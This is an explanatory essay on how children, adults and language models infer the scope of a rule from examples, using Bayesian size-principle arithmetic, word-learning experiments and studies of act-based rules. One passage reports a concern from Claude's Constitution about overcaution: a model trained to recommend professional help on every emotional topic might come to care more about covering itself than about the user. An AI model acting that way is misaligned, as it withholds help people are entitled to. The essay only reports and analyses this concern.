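# How learners infer the scope of a norm from demonstrations, and what that predicts for AI

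## What it means to infer the scope of a rule

A norm is a rule about what people may, must or must not do, which others expect them to follow. Its scope is the set of acts, outcomes, people and situations it covers. Children and adults learn many norms from a few examples, often without hearing the rule stated, so they have to infer its scope. Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, depend on a similar inference when they train a model on samples of good behaviour and hope it will behave well in situations the samples don't include.

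Suppose a girl knocks over her brother's tower of blocks and her father tells her off. She knows that she did something wrong, but not which rule she broke. It may have been "do not knock towers over". It may also have been "do not let towers fall", "do not touch your brother's things" or "do not spoil anyone else's work". The incident breaks all four, and they come apart only in cases her father never mentioned:

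| What happens next | Do not knock towers over | Do not let towers fall | Do not touch your brother's things | Do not spoil anyone else's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knocks over a tower she built herself | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| She watches the cat topple her brother's tower | allowed | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| She borrows her brother's crayons | allowed | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
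| She scribbles on a classmate's drawing | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, call this the underdetermination problem: what a teacher conveys is never enough to determine what the learner should do in every new case. Each further scolding can rule out a candidate rule, but no finite number of scoldings can rule out all but one.

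### The dimensions of scope

The four candidate rules differ from one another in several ways at once, and it helps to take the differences apart.

One question about a rule's scope is whether it covers only what people do or also what they allow. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) defines an act-based rule as one that prohibits intentionally producing an outcome but not merely allowing it, while an outcome-based rule prohibits both. Many familiar moral rules are act-based. For example, "Don't steal" prohibits stealing but doesn't require people to stop others from stealing (May, 2023, *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*). The girl may sit and watch the cat if the father's rule is act-based, but she has to get up if it is outcome-based.

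A rule can also cover only what a person intends, or extend to what she foresees but doesn't intend. May contrasts a child who makes a classmate cry to create a diversion with one who sets off the fire alarm knowing that the classmate will cry. Under strict liability, even an accident counts as a breach. May sees these broader rules as ordinary too, not just as legal curiosities. People count unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays as wrongs, even though these are omissions or side effects.

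The learner must also infer which people the rule covers. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, use "parochial" for norms that apply only to certain groups; an inclusive norm applies to everyone. A rule has people it binds and often people it protects, and the two can vary separately. A rule against stealing from members of one's own community specifies the victims, while a rule that only men may vote specifies the agents. The girl could conclude that the tower rule binds children but not adults, or that it protects her brother but not the boy next door.

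Whether a norm applies also depends on the setting. Using one's hands is right in handball and wrong in soccer, and hitting a sparring partner in the ring is different from hitting a colleague in the office. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) give these examples in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* and see no conflict between norms being relative in this way and being general. A norm applies to anyone who joins the practice, in any context of the right category. The learner's difficulty is working out what that category is.

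Even when someone states a rule in words, its wording and purpose can conflict. The standard example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a motor-car, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. The toy car is arguably a vehicle, yet the rule is meant to preserve peace and quiet, which a toy might not disturb much. People seem to have ways of handling such conflicts. Levine and colleagues (2024) propose that they imagine what the parties would have agreed to.

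A set of rules leaves most possible actions unmentioned, so the learner needs a default for them. Stegall and colleagues describe two, which philosophers call closure principles. Under natural liberty, anything no rule forbids is permitted, so a child who hears "You can't play in the living room" may play anywhere else in the house. Under residual prohibition, anything no rule permits is forbidden, so a child who hears "You can play in the living room" may play only there.

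Leaving the defaults aside, suppose each remaining question about a rule's scope has two possible answers: whether it concerns an act or an outcome, whether it concerns what is intended or what is foreseen, whom it binds, whom it protects, whether it applies in one setting or all, and whether its wording or its purpose matters. A single telling-off then has up to 2⁶ = 64 readings. Real learners plainly do not go through them all, so they must bring something to the situation that makes most of them not worth considering.

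### What the learner has to go on

Hart imagines a father who takes off his hat on the way into church and tells his son, "Look: this is the right way to behave on such occasions." The boy has received a compliant example, meaning one that follows the rule, but he still has to work out how much of it to copy. His father also used a particular hand, moved at a particular speed, and perhaps put the hat under the seat. Hart says the boy relies on common sense and on what he knows about the kinds of things adults consider important.

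If the father had not said "Look", the boy could not have been sure that a norm was involved. Schmidt and Rakoczy distinguish norms from mere regularities, such as a family's habit of going to the bakery on Saturday mornings, and warn that an observer cannot tell the two apart from conduct alone. Compliant examples also do not show where permitted behaviour ends.

A labelled violation, an example that someone marks as breaking the rule, shows that the rule forbids that particular case. The girl with the tower has exactly one. A learner with more examples can also draw on the pattern of the labels. In Nichols's account of moral learning in *Rational Rules*, children hear almost entirely about things people did and hardly ever about things people let happen. They can then reasonably infer an act-based rule, because a statistical principle favours the narrowest rule consistent with the examples.

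Learners also watch how people respond to others' behaviour. When someone else is criticised, challenged or punished, learners see that the act was a violation without suffering the consequences themselves. The absence of punishment can be informative too. Parents tell children not to lie and rarely spell out the exceptions, but May notes that over time children see that nobody gets punished for white lies. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a lie going unpunished suggests an exception only if somebody noticed the lie and would have objected if it broke the rule.

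Language learning is a clearer example of learning from what does not occur. English speakers say "she made the rabbit disappear" and not "she disappeared the rabbit", though many other verbs allow both patterns ("she broke the cup"). *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) examines language models trained on CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. For verbs like "disappear", the models learned to assign the wrong pattern a lower probability than the right one, while verbs that allow both did not show the same gap. The models learned this limit on the pattern from ordinary conversation, without a list of errors.

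Hart's second father states the rule: "Every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church." This is a great improvement on demonstration, because the words identify the features that matter, and the boy no longer has to wonder whether it matters which hand he uses or whether he puts the hat under his seat. Hart thinks it is less of an improvement than it seems, because in doubtful cases a stated rule works much like an example. A rule against vehicles in the park supplies only a clear instance, the motor-car, and someone has to judge whether a new case resembles it closely enough in the relevant respects.

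A teacher can also give a reason. Telling the girl "He spent all morning on that" helps her more than a second scolding would, because it suggests that the rule is about other people's work rather than towers. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith say that the company tries to explain any rules it wants Claude to follow. Anthropic expects good judgment and a few well-understood rules to generalize better than unexplained constraints. The document presents this as the company's current understanding and offers no experiment in support.

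### How a language model gets the same evidence

A language model is a large network of simple processing units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, which determine what text the model produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a series of stages. Each stage supplies a different mixture of the evidence above.

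Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The network processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and developers adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The text contains every kind of evidence about norms, including statutes, advice columns, court judgments, people behaving decently without comment, quarrels over who was in the wrong, and boasts from people who broke the rules and enjoyed it. Nobody points out to the model which examples to follow. Because its task is prediction, it has to learn to continue a description of a theft as well as one of an honest sale.

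Supervised fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which serve as demonstrations. For a chatbot, these are typically requests paired with answers to imitate. They are almost purely compliant examples, and they raise Hart's difficulty about the hat. Each answer has a tone, length and layout as well as content, and nothing in the pair shows which of these the developer cares about. Refusals are a partial exception because, although a refusal is itself compliant, it also shows that a rule covers the request.

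Developers can also fine-tune models on descriptions instead of demonstrations. Anthropic distinguishes training on machine-written documents, in the style of pretraining text, from training on chat transcripts. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* makes the same distinction for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One set of training data consisted of invented blog posts, emails, research papers and Reddit threads describing a world in which Gemini has the desired traits, and the other consisted of prompts with responses. The invented documents resemble the father who states the rule, and the prompts with responses resemble the father who takes off his hat.

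In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the training process rewards desirable ones and penalises undesirable ones, often based on human preferences. A penalty is the part of training most like the father's telling-off, and it has the same defect. In its simplest form, it is one number for a whole answer, so it does not identify which feature of the answer was at fault.

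Examples can also reach a model after training, through its input. A user might paste in ten comments that a moderator removed and ten that the moderator left up, then ask about a new one. The model picks up the pattern from the input without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning.

The order of these stages complicates any comparison with children. By the time a model is trained on its first demonstration of good conduct, it has processed more writing about rules than any person could read. If it then applies a demonstrated rule widely or narrowly, the cause may be the demonstrations or the expectations it acquired in pretraining, and we cannot always tell which from its behaviour alone.

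### Too wide, too narrow, and by whose measure

A learner overgeneralizes a constraint by applying it to cases the teacher didn't intend, and undergeneralizes it by failing to apply it to cases the teacher did intend. A learner can do both with the same constraint. If the father meant to protect everyone's work, a girl who never again touches her brother's crayons but scribbles on a classmate's drawing has overgeneralized about the crayons and undergeneralized about the drawing. So counting only one kind of mistake gives little evidence of whether a learner is "too cautious" overall.

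*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) provides a simple example of overgeneralization. In the paper, language models had to write in altered versions of English, one of which involved double verbs and an invented ending, "-qw". Two models, Llama and Qwen, both produced the word "togetherqw", but in different ways. In one run, Llama attached the ending to verbs, nouns and adverbs, and eventually fell into repetition. In one of Qwen's runs, the ending went on the verbs, and "together" seems to have received it because it stood in for a verb phrase that the sentence left out. So two learners can make the same mistake while following different rules, and those rules would lead them to make different mistakes elsewhere.

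Askell and Carlsmith worry about a kind of generalization that the sets T and L do not fully capture. Suppose training teaches Claude to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes up, even in the unusual cases where this does not serve the person. The rule would then apply to too many conversations, which is ordinary overgeneralization. But they fear that the model might also conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Because that is a trait rather than a rule about emotional topics, it could affect unrelated conversations.

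Both definitions assume that the teacher meant something definite, and sometimes the teacher did not. Hart argues that people who make rules suffer from a "relative indeterminacy of aim" as well as from ignorance of the future. In his example, whoever banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet mattered more than motor-cars, but not whether it mattered more than children with electric toys, because the question had not come up. For such a case T has no boundary yet, and neither error is possible until somebody draws one. An experiment that counts errors therefore needs cases whose status the teacher settled beforehand.

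The definitions also help separate two questions that are often confused, whether models infer scope as people do and whether they infer the scope that was meant. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) addresses the first question. It compares how statements about "all bears", "some bears" and just "bears" limit the conclusions that humans and vision-language models (which process images as well as text) draw about a category, and it finds general agreement between the two. This is good evidence that the models read scope in a human-like way, but it is not evidence that a model trained on a developer's demonstrations will learn the rule the developer meant.

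Inferring a rule's scope "as people do" could mean different things, because adults and children can draw opposite conclusions from the same obligations. Stegall and colleagues told 40 adults that the mice on a farm must visit the red barn and must visit the yellow barn, then asked about a mouse visiting the green one. The adults leaned towards allowing it, with an average rating of 2.68 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 meant "forbidden". Of 33 children aged four to six who heard a simpler version, 23 said it was not okay. The samples are small and the adults' lean was mild. Still, a model that answered like the children would be human-like but wrong if the farmer thought like the adults.

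The mismatch can also arise when people agree with one another. Someone who wants a coding assistant to report any security flaw it finds, not just to avoid adding new ones, has an outcome-based rule in mind. If the demonstrations happened to contain no flaws left by others, a learner with the usual human leaning towards act-based rules would wrongly infer that it only had to avoid adding flaws itself.

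Human-likeness is still worth measuring, both for psychology and for training. May suggests that if AI systems fail to learn moral rules under the same conditions as children, this might count against Nichols's theory of how children learn them. In training, human-likeness matters because people who write demonstrations choose them much as they would for a human pupil and leave out whatever the pupil would fill in.

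## The theory of narrow and broad inference from examples

Psychologists often model how a learner infers the rest of a rule from examples with Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising confidence in a hypothesis when new evidence comes in. Each hypothesis is a candidate rule, and the formula combines how plausible that rule seemed beforehand with how probable the examples would be if it were the true one. Under a simple assumption about where examples come from, the formula implies that a learner should often read a prohibition narrowly after seeing people break it and broadly after seeing people keep it.

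### The size principle

Call a candidate rule h and the examples X. The prior, p(h), is the learner's confidence in h before the examples arrive. The likelihood, p(X | h), is the probability of getting those examples if h is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the total for all the candidates h′, so that the final confidences add up to one:

p(h | X) = [p(X | h) × p(h)] / [Σ p(X | h′) × p(h′)]

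The divisor is the same for every candidate rule, so it cancels in any comparison between two rules. The odds between them after the examples equal the odds before the examples multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods.

To calculate a likelihood, the learner has to assume something about how the examples arose. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, assumed strong sampling, meaning that the examples are random draws from the cases the true rule covers. If a candidate rule h covers |h| equally likely cases, each has probability 1/|h|. The probabilities of independent draws multiply, so n examples have probability (1/|h|)ⁿ if h covers them all, and zero if it misses any.

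According to the size principle, when a small rule and a large rule both fit n examples, the examples favor the small rule by a factor of (large size / small size)ⁿ. The large rule loses support because it also allows many other examples, none of which appeared.

*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a computer program that produces numbers up to 100 according to a hidden rule. There are 7 powers of two in that range and 50 even numbers. If the program has produced only the number 2, the evidence favors "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 7 to 1. Once it has produced 2, 16 and 4, the ratio is about 364 to 1.

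### Ten acts and two rules

Suppose there are ten acts a child might do, and two rules her parents might have in mind. The narrow rule forbids acts 1 and 2. The broad rule forbids acts 1 to 8. At first, she finds the two rules equally plausible.

Her parents scold her three times, each time for act 1 or act 2. These are labelled violations, and under strong sampling they are random draws from the forbidden acts. If the narrow rule is true, each has probability 1/2, and the three together have probability (1/2)³ = 1/8. If the broad rule is true, the probability of all three is (1/8)³ = 1/512, so the scoldings are 64 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one.

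Now suppose that, instead of being scolded, she watches her well-behaved older sister do three things, each either act 9 or act 10. These are compliant examples, so the relevant set is the acts each rule permits. The narrow rule permits eight acts (3 to 10) and the broad rule permits two (9 and 10). The three examples have probability 1/512 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one, so they favour the broad rule by 64 to 1.

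Only the broad rule forbids act 5, which has not come up. The child's confidence that an act is forbidden should be the sum of her confidence in each rule that forbids it, so for act 5 it equals her confidence in the broad rule.

| Examples so far | Confidence that act 5 is forbidden, after violations among acts 1 and 2 | Confidence that act 5 is forbidden, after compliant examples among acts 9 and 10 |
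|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 20% | 80% |
| Two | 6% | 94% |
| Three | 1.5% | 98.5% |

The same child, reasoning in the same way, reaches opposite views of act 5 depending only on which kind of example she sees. If she sees one of each, they cancel out and she is back at 50%.

The symmetry comes from the numbers in the example, though, and in real life most acts are permitted. Suppose there are a thousand possible acts and the two rules forbid the same ones as before. Three violations still favour the narrow rule by 64 to 1. But the narrow rule now permits 998 acts and the broad rule 992, so a single compliant example favours the broad rule by only 998 to 992. The child would have to watch about 690 compliant acts, none of them among acts 3 to 8, to reach 64 to 1. Compliant examples are strong evidence for a broad prohibition only when they cluster in a small part of what people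 could have done.

### When someone picks the examples first and labels them afterwards

Strong sampling is a claim about how examples are chosen, and it can be false. Suppose the parents write the ten acts on slips of paper, draw three from a hat, and tell the child whether the rule forbids each one. They happen to draw act 1, act 2 and act 1 again, and say "forbidden" each time.

The probability of drawing those slips is (1/10)³ under either rule, because the draw doesn't depend on the rule. Both rules also make the label "forbidden" certain for all three acts. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 to 1, and the child should be as unsure about act 5 as she was at the start. The same holds if all three slips are permitted acts. This is called weak sampling, and it removes the preference for the smaller rule. Examples can still eliminate a rule that gives the wrong label, but they can't favour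 one surviving rule over another.

The child with the hat will usually learn which rule is right. Six of the ten slips carry acts on which the rules disagree, so three draws have only a 6.4% chance of missing all six. She could go wrong by mistaking one process for the other. If she thought that her parents were picking typical violations, she would reach a conclusion at odds of 64 to 1 from slips that gave no evidence about act 5.

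### The dispute over word learning

Much of the evidence that people follow the size principle comes from experiments on learning words, where the problem has the same structure. A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep" doesn't know whether the word means Dalmatian, dog or animal. Hearing more Dalmatians called feps won't rule out "dog", since every Dalmatian is a dog. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) proposed that learners notice a suspicious coincidence, since it would be odd for the first three feps all to be Dalmatians if "fep" meant any dog.

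In one study, adults and young children saw either one example of a made-up word or three nearly identical ones, then chose which other objects the word applied to. After seeing one example, such as a Dalmatian, adults extended the word to 76% of the other objects of the same general kind, such as other breeds of dog. After seeing three, they extended it to 9%. Among children, the figure fell from 40% to 6%.

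Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words*, suspected a simpler cause than estimating probabilities: seeing three Dalmatians side by side encourages learners to compare them closely and remember their shared details, which leads them to generalize narrowly. When they showed the examples one at a time, the effect reversed. The original effect did not return with six examples, although the size principle predicts a much stronger effect with six than with three.

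| Experiment | Wider use of the word after one example | Wider use after several similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Tenenbaum, adults, examples shown together | 76% | 9% |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, children, examples shown together | 40% | 6% |
| Spencer and colleagues, three shown together | 48% | 11% |
| Spencer and colleagues, three shown in sequence | 31% | 53% |
| Spencer and colleagues, six shown in sequence | 40% | 52% |
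| Spencer and colleagues, three shown together, three-example trials first | 25% and 16% (two experiments) | 17% and 11% |

The sequential experiments also differed from the original in trial order, with the three-example trials coming before the one-example trials. Spencer and colleagues ran the two experiments in the last row to check whether the order mattered. They concluded that it didn't, but their figures suggest it did. With the examples side by side, putting the three-example trials first cut the difference from 38 percentage points to 8 in one experiment and 4 in the other.

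*Still Suspicious* (Lewis and Frank, 2018) settled most of this. Its 12 experiments, with 50 adults each, varied the timing of the examples, the order of the trials, the labels and the grouping of trials, and reproduced both the original effect and the reversal. Only the order of trials reliably predicted the size of the effect. When one-example trials came first, the effect was large (between 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations) whether people saw the examples together or in sequence, but when three-example trials came first, it was about zero or slightly reversed.

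Lewis and Frank propose that someone who has just seen three green peppers treats the next green pepper as the fourth in a series, and so interprets it narrowly too. On this account, the size principle still applies, but to four examples rather than one. The explanation fits one result poorly, because the pattern was the same when the fourth pepper had a different name, which should have marked it as the start of a new series. Lewis and Frank suggest that participants paid little attention to the names.

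Giving each person only one trial avoids the problem of order. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) did this with 511 adults in an unpublished report, *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*. People generalized more narrowly from three examples than from one, and neither showing the examples in sequence nor showing the same photograph three times made a significant difference. The result for repeated photographs fits poorly with a strict reading of the theory, because a repeated photograph is not a new draw and should add no evidence.

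The evidence from children is less settled. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, reasoned that a learner can notice a suspicious coincidence about Labradors only if "Labrador" is already among her hypotheses. In their simulations of the Bayesian model, the effect grew as the simulated children knew more categories. Real children showed the opposite pattern. The first experiment tested 41 children whose parents filled in a vocabulary survey. Those who knew fewer categories extended the word to other breeds 26% of the time after one example and never after three, while those who knew more categories showed no difference. A second experiment, which gave 23 new children three examples, found the same split. The groups were small, roughly ten children per cell, but the result is hard to dismiss because it appeared in both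 samples.

Some of the same researchers later built a rival model out of simulated neural activity. *Learning Words in Space and Time*, by Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, reports that this model fitted the data of Spencer and colleagues better than the Bayesian one did, even after a penalty for having 19 adjustable parameters against 2. On the experiment with six examples, the Bayesian model did worse than a model that answered at random. However, the sequential data both models were fitted to came from experiments that ran the three-example trials first. If Lewis and Frank are right about the effect of trial order, the neural model fits the results well but attributes them to the wrong cause.

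People seem to adjust their conclusions to how the examples were sampled, but only partly. In five earlier experiments, Lewis and Frank compared examples from a knowledgeable teacher with examples from a source that did not know the word. Together, the experiments confirmed an earlier finding that people generalize more narrowly from the teacher's examples, but the effect was smaller than in the original study. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when he told them that the examples came from the category itself, but did not follow it consistently.

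So adults do narrow their conclusions when they see several similar examples, and the effect is large under ordinary conditions. It also depends on which examples they think belong together. None of these experiments involved a rule of conduct, and all of them used examples of what a word covers. For a prohibition, those examples correspond to the labelled violations in the ten-act case, so the prediction about compliant examples needs separate evidence.

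### Inferring prohibitions from what people do

Inferring a norm from compliant behaviour poses a difficulty that inferring it from words does not. People choose what they want to do from among the things they are allowed to do, rather than choosing at random, so an action that nobody takes may be permitted but unappealing. For example, a child whose sister never eats the cat's food can't tell from this alone whether a rule forbids it.

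Inverse constraint learning deals with this by comparing what people did with what they would have done if nothing were forbidden. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry developed a version of it for machines that learn from demonstrations. The algorithm is given the demonstrators' goals and the drawbacks of different routes to them. It calculates how probable each course of action would be without any prohibitions, with better courses exponentially more probable. Of the possible prohibitions that no demonstration breaks, it then adds the one that would remove the most probability, which is the one against what people had most reason to do but never did. It repeats this until another prohibition would barely improve the fit.

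Suppose everyone crossing a room walks around a rug, even though the direct path runs over it. Nobody walks on the strip of floor behind the sofa either, but that strip leads nowhere. The algorithm first infers that walking on the rug is forbidden.

This is the size principle with each act weighted by how tempting it is. In the ten-act case, if acts 3 to 8 are each three times as tempting as act 9 or act 10, three compliant examples drawn from acts 9 and 10 favour the broad rule by 1,000 to 1, instead of 64 to 1. If acts 3 to 8 are each only a tenth as tempting as act 9 or act 10, the same three examples favour it by about 2 to 1.

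The method favours broad prohibitions because forbidding anything the demonstrators did not do makes what they did do more probable. Each added prohibition of this kind improves the fit, so without a stopping point the algorithm would forbid everything it had not seen. The method also relies on the demonstrators obeying the norms, because a single person walking across the rug would remove the rug from the list of prohibitions.

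*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) treats a norm as a cause of behaviour that everyone in a setting shares, while desires vary from person to person. Someone who carries a tray across a cafeteria may just like tidiness. If many different people do it, a shared norm becomes the better explanation.

They tested the idea on 200 American adults with two short stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on the table, and Casey sees this and either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, someone drops crumpled paper in the street. In the tray story, participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely to exist once Bailey had left the tray, and more likely again if Casey objected. Bayesian models that combined norms and desires reproduced this pattern, and their predictions correlated with participants' judgments at 0.94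 to 0.98.

Those correlations somewhat overstate the support for the theory. A model with desires but no norms also reached 0.94 on the tray story, and Tan and Ong found that story's results hard to interpret. The clearest finding is qualitative. People combine one person's conduct with another's reaction, and they treat a breach that nobody objects to as evidence against the norm. The study also tested only inferences about whether a norm existed, not how far it reached, which the size principle addresses.

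### Five predictions

The theory so far yields five predictions about how a learner will judge the scope of a rule.

1. Labelled violations yield narrow prohibitions. If all the violations fall within a small set of acts, the rule that forbids only that set gains with each one, by a factor of four per example in the ten-act case. This assumes that the learner takes the violations as typical of what the rule forbids, and that the narrow rule is among the rules she considers at all.

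2. Compliant examples yield broad prohibitions. The rule that permits least, while still permitting everything the learner has seen, gains with each example. The effect is strong when the examples cluster and when the missing acts were tempting. It is faint when the two rules permit nearly the same acts, as in the case with a thousand of them.

3. Varied examples widen scope. One violation at act 6 gives the narrow rule a likelihood of zero, however well it was doing before. The scope then widens only as far as the examples require. If a third rule forbids acts 1 to 4, violations at acts 1, 2 and 4 eliminate the narrow rule but favour this middle one over the broad rule by 8 to 1. Xu and Tenenbaum saw the same in word learning: after three dogs of different breeds, adults extended the word to 91% of other dogs but only 4% of other animals. After three different animals, they extended it to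 87% of other animals. What widens is the category that the examples belong to. Varied compliant examples therefore widen the range of permitted acts, and so shrink the prohibition.

4. Earlier rules shift expectations. A learner who has found that nine out of ten earlier rules were broad has reason to start at 9 to 1 in favour of the broad rule. After one violation at act 1 she still leans towards it, by 9 to 4. After two she leans the other way, by 16 to 9. A belief of this sort about what rules are generally like is an overhypothesis, and it should matter most when examples are few.

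5. Stated reasons select among hypotheses that fit equally well. Suppose one rule forbids acts 1 to 4 and another forbids acts 1, 2, 5 and 6. Violations at acts 1 and 2 fit both, and since the rules are the same size, more of the same will never separate them. A reason can. If acts 1 to 4 are noisy and acts 5 and 6 are quiet, a parent who says "the baby is asleep" is far more likely to have the first rule in mind. For a Bayesian learner the remark is one more piece of evidence, with a likelihood under each rule like any other.

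The same reasoning applies to inferring whom a rule binds. Partington and colleagues treat a parochial norm as a smaller hypothesis nested inside an inclusive one, so a learner can infer that a rule binds only one group without being told whom it leaves out.

The first two predictions matter most for language models because supervised fine-tuning relies heavily on compliant examples. If a model learned as the theory describes, compliant examples that covered only a small part of acceptable conduct would tend to make it apply prohibitions too broadly. A model that learned a rule only from flagged violations would tend to apply it too narrowly.

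### Why a trained network may depart from the predictions

Developers choose their training examples, often concentrating on cases that earlier models got wrong, rather than drawing them at random from the acts a rule covers. If a team collects harmful requests only in English because those are easy to find, a learner that assumes strong sampling will conclude that the rule applies only to requests in English. A learner that knew how the team chose the examples would not conclude this, but fine-tuning examples seldom come with that information. Developers can also choose examples that convey a rule's scope better than random ones would. For instance, a single helpful answer to a request that sounds alarming but is harmless shows that the rule does not cover every alarming request.

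The model's expectations from pretraining act as its prior. A Bayesian learner would quickly overcome even a strong prior. In the ten-act case, five violations are enough to overturn odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the broad rule. But nobody has specified the model's prior, so nobody can calculate how many examples the model should need.

The biggest difference between a Bayesian learner and a neural network is how they learn. A Bayesian learner keeps a set of candidate rules and adjusts its confidence in each. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, keeps a single set of weights and repeatedly makes small changes to it to reduce the error on the examples. If two rules give equally low error, nothing in the procedure weighs them by size, and it ends up with whichever it reaches first from its starting point.

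Whether the size of a rule affects the error depends on what the model has to predict. Suppose a chatbot is learning which of ten requests to refuse. Developers commonly treat the request as given and score only the answer. If the training data is three examples of refusing request 1 or 2, a model that refuses only those two requests scores the same as one that refuses requests 1 to 8. As with the slips in the hat, the first prediction no longer follows.

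The case is different when the ten acts are things the chatbot might do in its own answers, because it then has to predict the acts themselves. If the demonstrations contain only acts 9 and 10, a model that spreads its probability evenly over acts 3 to 10 gives each demonstrated act a probability of 1/8, while a model that spreads it evenly over acts 9 and 10 gives each 1/2. Training therefore favours the restricted model, which matches the second prediction. But a model that only does acts 9 and 10 may have picked up a habit without learning that the other acts are forbidden, and it might still approve of act 5 when a user asks about it.

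Training usually passes over the same examples more than once, and each pass pushes the model further in the same direction, although a repeated example carries no new information. Some learners may also generalize more widely as examples accumulate, rather than more narrowly as the Bayesian models predict. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, point out that leading models of how people categorize things predict this widening. In many of these models, a new case belongs to a category if it resembles the stored examples closely enough, and every stored example adds a little more resemblance. If fine-tuning works this way, training on a hundred similar violations would lead the model to apply a prohibition more broadly, whereas the size principle predicts that the model would apply it more narrowly.

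## Experiments on acts, outcomes and unmentioned cases

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and several colleagues have tested whether people interpret prohibitions narrowly, as they do new words. They began with the difference between doing something and letting it happen.

### Inferring a rule from one violation

Act-based rules might seem odd to a utilitarian, who judges conduct by its overall consequences, because a theft does the same damage whether a person commits it or fails to prevent it. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) proposed that children could learn these narrower rules by applying the size principle to sparse and ambiguous evidence. Most researchers at the time thought either that emotions drive such non-utilitarian judgments or that the distinctions come from an innate moral grammar, an idea inspired by Noam Chomsky's theory of language.

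Participants in the experiments inferred rules from sample violations. A single violation, in which someone brought about the outcome on purpose, was enough for them to infer that the rule was act-based.

Suppose a newcomer to a farm knows only that Ann broke a rule about a gate by opening it. Ben then walks past the open gate without closing it. He has also broken the rule if it is outcome-based, but not if it is act-based.

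The size principle favours the act-based rule because it forbids only acts like Ann's, while the outcome-based rule also forbids omissions like Ben's. But the advantage is small. If opening the gate and leaving it open are equally common, Ann's violation favours the act-based rule by 2 to 1, so a newcomer who started out undecided would become 67% sure of that rule.

So people who feel sure of the act-based reading after one violation are probably relying on something besides the violation. Most likely, they had a prior that favored the act-based reading before they heard about Ann.

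However, a learner could also become confident without any such prior, because omissions are easy to commit. If one person opens the gate and fifty walk past it, 51 people violate an outcome-based rule but only one violates an act-based rule. Someone who counts this way should take Ann's case as favouring the act-based rule by 51 to 1. The theory doesn't specify whether people count every passer-by or only those who noticed the gate and could easily have closed it.

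Asking people about the rule before they hear of any violation could separate the two explanations. So could changing what they know about other rules, which should alter their prior but not the number of ways to break the new rule. Ayars and Nichols took the second approach.

### Learning what rules are usually like

Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect act-based rules because most of the rules they come across are act-based. Such an expectation would be an overhypothesis, a term they take from the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

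In the first study, some participants learned three outcome-based rules and others learned three act-based ones, and then everyone learned a new rule. Those who had learned the outcome-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. An overhypothesis predicts this, because the earlier rules were evidence about the new one only in showing what rules tend to be like. A simpler explanation is that the outcome-based rules may just have reminded participants that a rule can forbid letting something happen, which may never occur to most people.

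The second study makes that explanation less likely. Participants learned either one outcome-based rule or three, so both groups had seen that a rule could be outcome-based. Yet those who learned three were more likely than those who learned one to think that a new rule was outcome-based. Three reminders may work better than one, but we would also expect the effect to grow with the number of rules if people treated each rule as evidence.

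The third study was about accidents instead of omissions. One group of participants saw examples of act-based laws, and the other saw examples of strict-liability laws, which people can break by accident. The strict-liability group was more likely to think that a new rule also covered accidents. This manipulation was subtler, and the result shows that people can form expectations about more than one dimension of scope.

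A simple calculation illustrates how such learning might work. Suppose a person has met ten rules, nine act-based and one outcome-based, and takes the share of outcome-based rules she has met as the probability that the next one will be outcome-based. She learns a few more rules in an experiment, then hears of one intentional violation of a new rule. This evidence favours the act-based reading by 2 to 1.

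| Rules she learns in the experiment | Chance that the new rule is outcome-based, before the violation | The same chance after the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Three act-based | 8% | 4% |
| None | 10% | 5% |
| One outcome-based | 18% | 10% |
| Three outcome-based | 31% | 18% |

Three outcome-based rules roughly triple the learner's expectation that a new rule will be outcome-based, while three more act-based rules hardly change it because she already expected act-based rules. If people learn like this, most of the difference in the first study came from the group that learned outcome-based rules.

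The calculation assumes that an adult has met only ten rules, which is far too few. If she had met a thousand in the same proportions, three outcome-based rules would raise her expectation from 10% to about 10.3%, a change too small for an experiment of ordinary size to detect. So the participants can't simply have been adding the new rules to all the rules they had met before. It seems more likely that they treated the rules in the experiment as a separate group and learned what that group was like, much as a child who changes schools learns that the new school is strict.

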